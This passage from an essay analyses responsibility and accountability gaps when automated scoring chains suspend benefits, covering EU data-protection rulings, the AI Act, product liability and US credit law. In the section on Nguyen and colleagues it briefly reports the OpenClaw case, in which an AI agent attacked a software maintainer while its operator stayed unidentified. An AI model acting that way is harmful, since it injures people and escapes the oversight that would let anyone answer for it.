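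Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) answers this second point by arguing that there are several gaps, caused by organisations and laws as well as by learning machines. All four could occur in the benefits chain. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the suspension (a culpability gap). The caseworkers may be unable to explain, even to themselves, why they stopped the payment (a gap in moral accountability), and the agency may be unable to explain it to a tribunal (a gap in public accountability). The engineer who built the fraud model may not know that he has any obligation to claimants, because he doesn't know that his scores stop payments (a gap in active responsibility). A fine would address the blame but wouldn't make the engineer aware of that obligation. The paper recommends designing systems, including the organisations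 around them, so that they respond to human reasons and so that at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is a status that institutions confer, like being a company director, and that in some arrangements there is nobody on whom they could confer it. Trying harder within such an arrangement won't help, because the arrangement itself has to change. They list 20 conditions under which this can happen, drawn from 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals. One is that the actor at the centre of the case can't be punished or learn from punishment, which is true of an AI agent. Another is "nominal responsibility", in which somebody is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. The conditions can reinforce one another. For instance, a long supply chain makes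 a system harder to understand and gives each firm someone else to blame.

The claim is narrower than the title suggests. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale. At one end are problems that an organisation can fix with existing measures, such as making it clear which team does what. Most of the conditions fall in the middle and need new rules or incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where no candidate has the capacities it requires. Their example is the AI system itself, and a tribunal has little reason to hold the fraud model to account when it can question the firm that sold it. The evidence is also limited, since a single researcher coded the interviews, which the team had conducted for a broader project. Still, the OpenClaw case shows that the problem occurs in practice. The agent's operator remained unidentifiable for more than a week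 after the agent attacked the software maintainer, and by the maintainer's estimate about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

### Who can answer when nobody is to blame

One reply to the gap is that an organisation can answer for something that no individual controlled. Perhaps nobody at the agency weighed this claimant's score, but the agency chose to buy a service that didn't require anyone to, and decided that one click would be enough. A tribunal can criticise those choices without finding a caseworker at fault. This works less well when the fault lies in how several organisations' products fit together, unless one of them agrees or is required to answer for the combination. Holding the organisation responsible can also put too little pressure on the people inside it. If the agency pays compensation from its budget and nobody's work changes, the next claimant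 faces the same risk.

Another reply is that liability doesn't have to depend on fault. Under strict liability, someone pays for the harm even if they took every reasonable care. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared an AI system to a dog that bites, saying "you are not going to sue the dog" but its owner. Strict liability helps the claimant greatly, because she can recover her £900 without showing who chose the cut-off or why. The agency and its suppliers can then argue over how to divide the cost, and the Shapley value is a reasonable way to do it if they have agreed on a list of contributions in advance. Nguyen and colleagues accept that liability regardless of fault can relocate the problem, but not that it can restore accountability. That seems right if accountability includes explaining and justifying what happened, since a firm can pay without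 explaining anything. Strict liability can also make firms reluctant to offer useful systems, or lead them to insure against errors they could have prevented.

The remaining reply is to name an owner before anything goes wrong. The agency could appoint an official to answer for every suspension the chain produces, whoever caused it. Matthias's objection has less force here, because the official accepts the role knowing that the system will make mistakes she can't predict individually. Her duty is to find out how often it makes them and act on the answer. The same approach would have helped with OpenClaw, by requiring someone to register as the agent's owner before releasing it.

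An owner without real authority would be another moral crumple zone, so the agency would have to let her see the scores as well as the labels, change the rule that one click is enough, and halt suspensions without permission from the people who want the savings. The platform firm controls the cut-off, so she would also need a contract that lets her demand a different cut-off. If superiors refuse her written request for these powers, the record should show who refused, because that person has taken over part of the decision.

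## What does the law require of each party in the chain?

Naming an official to answer for every suspension would be the agency's choice, but some laws already impose duties on the parties in a chain. The European Union's are among the most detailed. If the benefits agency is in an EU country, the claimant might rely on data protection law, the AI Act, or the rules that make manufacturers pay for defective products.

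### When a score is itself the decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

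The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, established that SCHUFA's score could itself be such a decision. If the lender had made the only decision, SCHUFA would have had little responsibility under this rule.

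The rule has three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, which was easy to show once the score itself counted as the decision. Third, the decision must have a significant effect. The Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

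The Court also considered what would happen if the score counted only as a preparatory step. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it wouldn't have made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it, because banks generally don't have the information. The applicant could be left without the explanation they had a right to. The judges saw a risk that splitting the work among several parties would become a way round the law.

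As a result, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, put her case and challenge the decision. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

In a chain, the legal status of a score depends on what somebody else does with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. A supplier can therefore come under the rule because of the actions of its customers, or of their customers, whom it may not know.

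Suppose two benefits caseworkers review each proposed suspension, and each independently agrees to 80% of them. Both appear to be exercising judgement, but one agreement is enough to stop the payment, so it continues only if both refuse, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. A score of 0.60 or more would therefore stop the payment 96% of the time, which seems to fit the phrase "almost all cases". If both had to agree, it would stop the payment only 64% of the time, and a court might well reach a different conclusion. So the workflow tool's setting for how many caseworkers must agree could determine whether the fraud supplier's score is legally a decision.

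A court would also have to choose which step in the benefits chain counts as the decision. The Court of Justice asked whether the score played a "determining role", but in this chain the score, the label and the proposal all play one.

SCHUFA decides for itself why and how it uses people's data, which makes it a "controller" under the GDPR. But the benefits suppliers probably handle the agency's records on its instructions, which would make them "processors". The agency would then owe the claimant the explanation, and the GDPR would require the suppliers to help the agency respond. Their subcontractors would have to accept the same duties by contract. A claimant's request could therefore reach the fraud model's supplier even though that supplier has never dealt with the agency.

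### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, summarises what such a customer can ask for. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

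A good explanation for the benefits claimant might be that the model counted her two employers, and that with one employer she would have scored 0.41 (an invented figure), below the cut-off of 0.60. Writing this explanation requires both the supplier's model and the platform firm's cut-off. Lima and colleagues worried that explanations of this form make people seem to blame for the outcome, and she might read it as a criticism of her second job. But it would also show her the mistake she needs to challenge.

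A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must now give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. SCHUFA's refusal of OQ's request would therefore not be final today.

The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

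### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on two kinds of party. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work, as the benefits agency does. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits (Annex III).

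Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as benefits, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
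| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | no later than 2 August 2030 |

So nobody in the benefits chain has a high-risk duty yet. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the supplier's model is on sale before December 2027, the agency could lawfully use it without the Act's logs for more than two and a half years after that date. The exemption also gives a supplier some reason to put off large improvements.

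### Providers and deployers

A provider must build a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

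Because these are purposes, a supplier could argue that a log without the score or the version number serves them. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. A record of the input would have shown Fargo's detectives which picture West Fargo had searched.

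The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and stop using it. It must report a serious incident immediately.

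The duty to report risks is the first legal rule that would require the agency to tell anyone outside it about the caseworker's doubt about claimants with two jobs, but only if someone at the agency accepts that the doubt is a reason to suspect a risk. The term "serious incident" is narrower. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory pattern of suspensions could qualify, but one wrong suspension probably wouldn't.

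The duty to keep logs may not cover those on the workflow firm's servers, because the agency may not control them. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since police arrested Kimberlee Williams about 17 months after the last fraud they suspected her of.

It is also easy to assign oversight badly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that firms tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her intervention and how she escalates a problem. Even a complete record would not show that she catches errors, which reviewers often miss.

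### Who takes over when a system changes

A firm further down the chain becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the supplier designed its fraud model for online shops and the platform firm adapted it for benefits, the platform firm would be the provider.

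The July amendment specifies that, in that case, the original supplier must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it targeted access for testing. National authorities can fine a supplier that doesn't do this up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But a supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale may be enough, and the platform firm could still use the model.

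If the supplier instead provides a component of another firm's high-risk system, the two firms must agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give. The Act gives the agency no right to see that agreement or to demand anything from the supplier directly.

The step that did most harm in the benefits case may not count as AI. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and "0.60 or more is high risk" and "suspend payment if high risk" are both such rules. A regulator could treat the model, the label and the proposal as parts of one AI system, but the three firms selling them as separate products will be tempted to argue that only the model qualifies.

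The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. In SCHUFA, the Court rejected a similar argument about preparation. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so the Act would still cover the fraud model. The workflow firm might try to claim the exemption, and would then have to document its reasoning and register the system.

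### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives a person harmed by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right applies even when a person made the final choice, so it doesn't depend on whether two caseworkers' involvement made the decision a human one.

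BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to explanation to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's. In the benefits case, the duty to explain falls on the agency as deployer. It can tell the claimant that software labelled her "high risk", but it won't know why unless its contracts or the GDPR oblige the other firms to help.

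The starting date is also unclear. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendment didn't postpone it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and before then an agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

### Compensation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Firms further down the chain that substantially modify the product can also be liable. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

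Suppose hospital software recommends sending a patient home too early, a doctor agrees, and the patient falls and breaks her hip. She has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the software was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

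If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It owes her the same amount even if the doctor was also careless.

A manufacturer that kept no logs has none to disclose. If the AI Act required it to keep them, the patient could argue that it broke a safety rule, but a court would first have to accept that the logging rule is meant to prevent injuries like hers.

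The benefits claimant gets much less from the directive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a stopped payment. She would have a claim only if the suspension also caused a harm it covers, such as a medically recognised psychological illness.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The Commission put it forward in September 2022 for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so later that year. Claims like hers therefore depend on each country's own rules on fault and on the liability of public authorities.

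### An American contrast

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended many times, fits chains well. It covers the firms that supply information about people, the agencies that compile it into reports, and the companies that buy the reports.

A lender that refuses someone credit because of a credit report must tell her which agency produced it and, if the lender used a credit score, what the score was. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must pass her complaint to the firm that supplied the information, which must also investigate. She can therefore start a dispute without knowing which firm that was.

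The lender must also tell her that the credit agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an EU court could find that the agency did make the decision. The American approach requires less explanation, and a complaint can correct a wrong fact but not a badly chosen cut-off. It probably wouldn't cover the benefits chain if the fraud model scores only the benefits agency's own records.

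### Who must hold what in the benefits chain

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the law would require roughly the following of each party in the benefits chain, assuming the platform firm is the provider.

| Record | Who must keep it | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Score and model version | the platform firm, if its system logs them; the supplier as far as the contract says | the regulator; the agency through its contract |
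| Cut-off of 0.60 | the platform firm, if the label is part of the AI system | the regulator; the claimant as part of an explanation |
| Rule that proposes suspension | the workflow firm, only if the contract says so | the agency |
| The caseworkers' clicks | the agency, if it controls the log | the regulator; a court or tribunal |
| What the caseworkers saw, and why they agreed | nobody clearly | nobody, if it was never recorded |

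The claimant can also complain to the regulator if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The regulator can reach parties further up the chain than she can.

The hand-off from the platform firm to the workflow tool is the least protected. No rule in the Act specifically requires the score to be passed on with the label, or the firms to share a case number. If the workflow tool isn't AI, its maker owes the agency only what their contract provides. The hand-off from the supplier is nearly as unprotected if the supplier has ruled out high-risk uses. Nothing requires the agency to record that a caseworker declined to click, although its duty to monitor the system should give it a reason to.

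### Should the last user answer for everything?

Most regulation puts the responsibility on the organisation that uses the AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 paper, argues for spreading some of it up the supply chain, according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The user would remain the "primary responsible actor". Microsoft, which sells AI services to such users, funded the research. The company would have little reason to want regulation extended to suppliers, but it might benefit from users remaining primarily responsible.

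The argument is that users now answer for risks they can neither understand nor control. They could use contracts to request the missing information, but suppliers resist, citing confidentiality, and users have to know what to ask for. Strict rules can also discourage users from looking for problems, because close monitoring produces evidence against them, while an organisation that hardly monitors its system can plausibly claim ignorance.

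The best reason to hold the last user in the chain responsible comes from a Dutch benefits case. The tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to the paper, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for doing so. If the law divided responsibility according to knowledge, an agency could plead ignorance to reduce its share.

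The four criteria also point to different parties. In the benefits chain, the supplier knows the most about the model, the platform firm controls the cut-off, and the agency can best prevent harm because it can stop every suspension. The paper doesn't suggest how to weigh the criteria, and a claimant shouldn't have to wait while four organisations argue about it.

Making the user answer for everything can indirectly impose duties on suppliers. Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data. According to the paper, cloud companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers. The requirement probably worked because many large customers needed the same terms at once. A single benefits agency has less bargaining power, and a small charity using the same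 software would have almost none.

Since 2025, Britain's Treasury has also been able to bring a supplier under direct regulation if the supplier's failure could threaten confidence in the financial system. The largest AI companies could qualify, but a small firm with a faulty fraud model would not, even if its scores harmed many people.

The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. The agency should answer to the claimant for the whole suspension, because she can find the agency and it chose the chain. The four criteria are more useful for deciding what the other firms owe the agency and the regulator, where nobody needs to calculate exact shares. A supplier that knows its model misreads second jobs should have to disclose that, whether its share of the blame is 30% or 60%.
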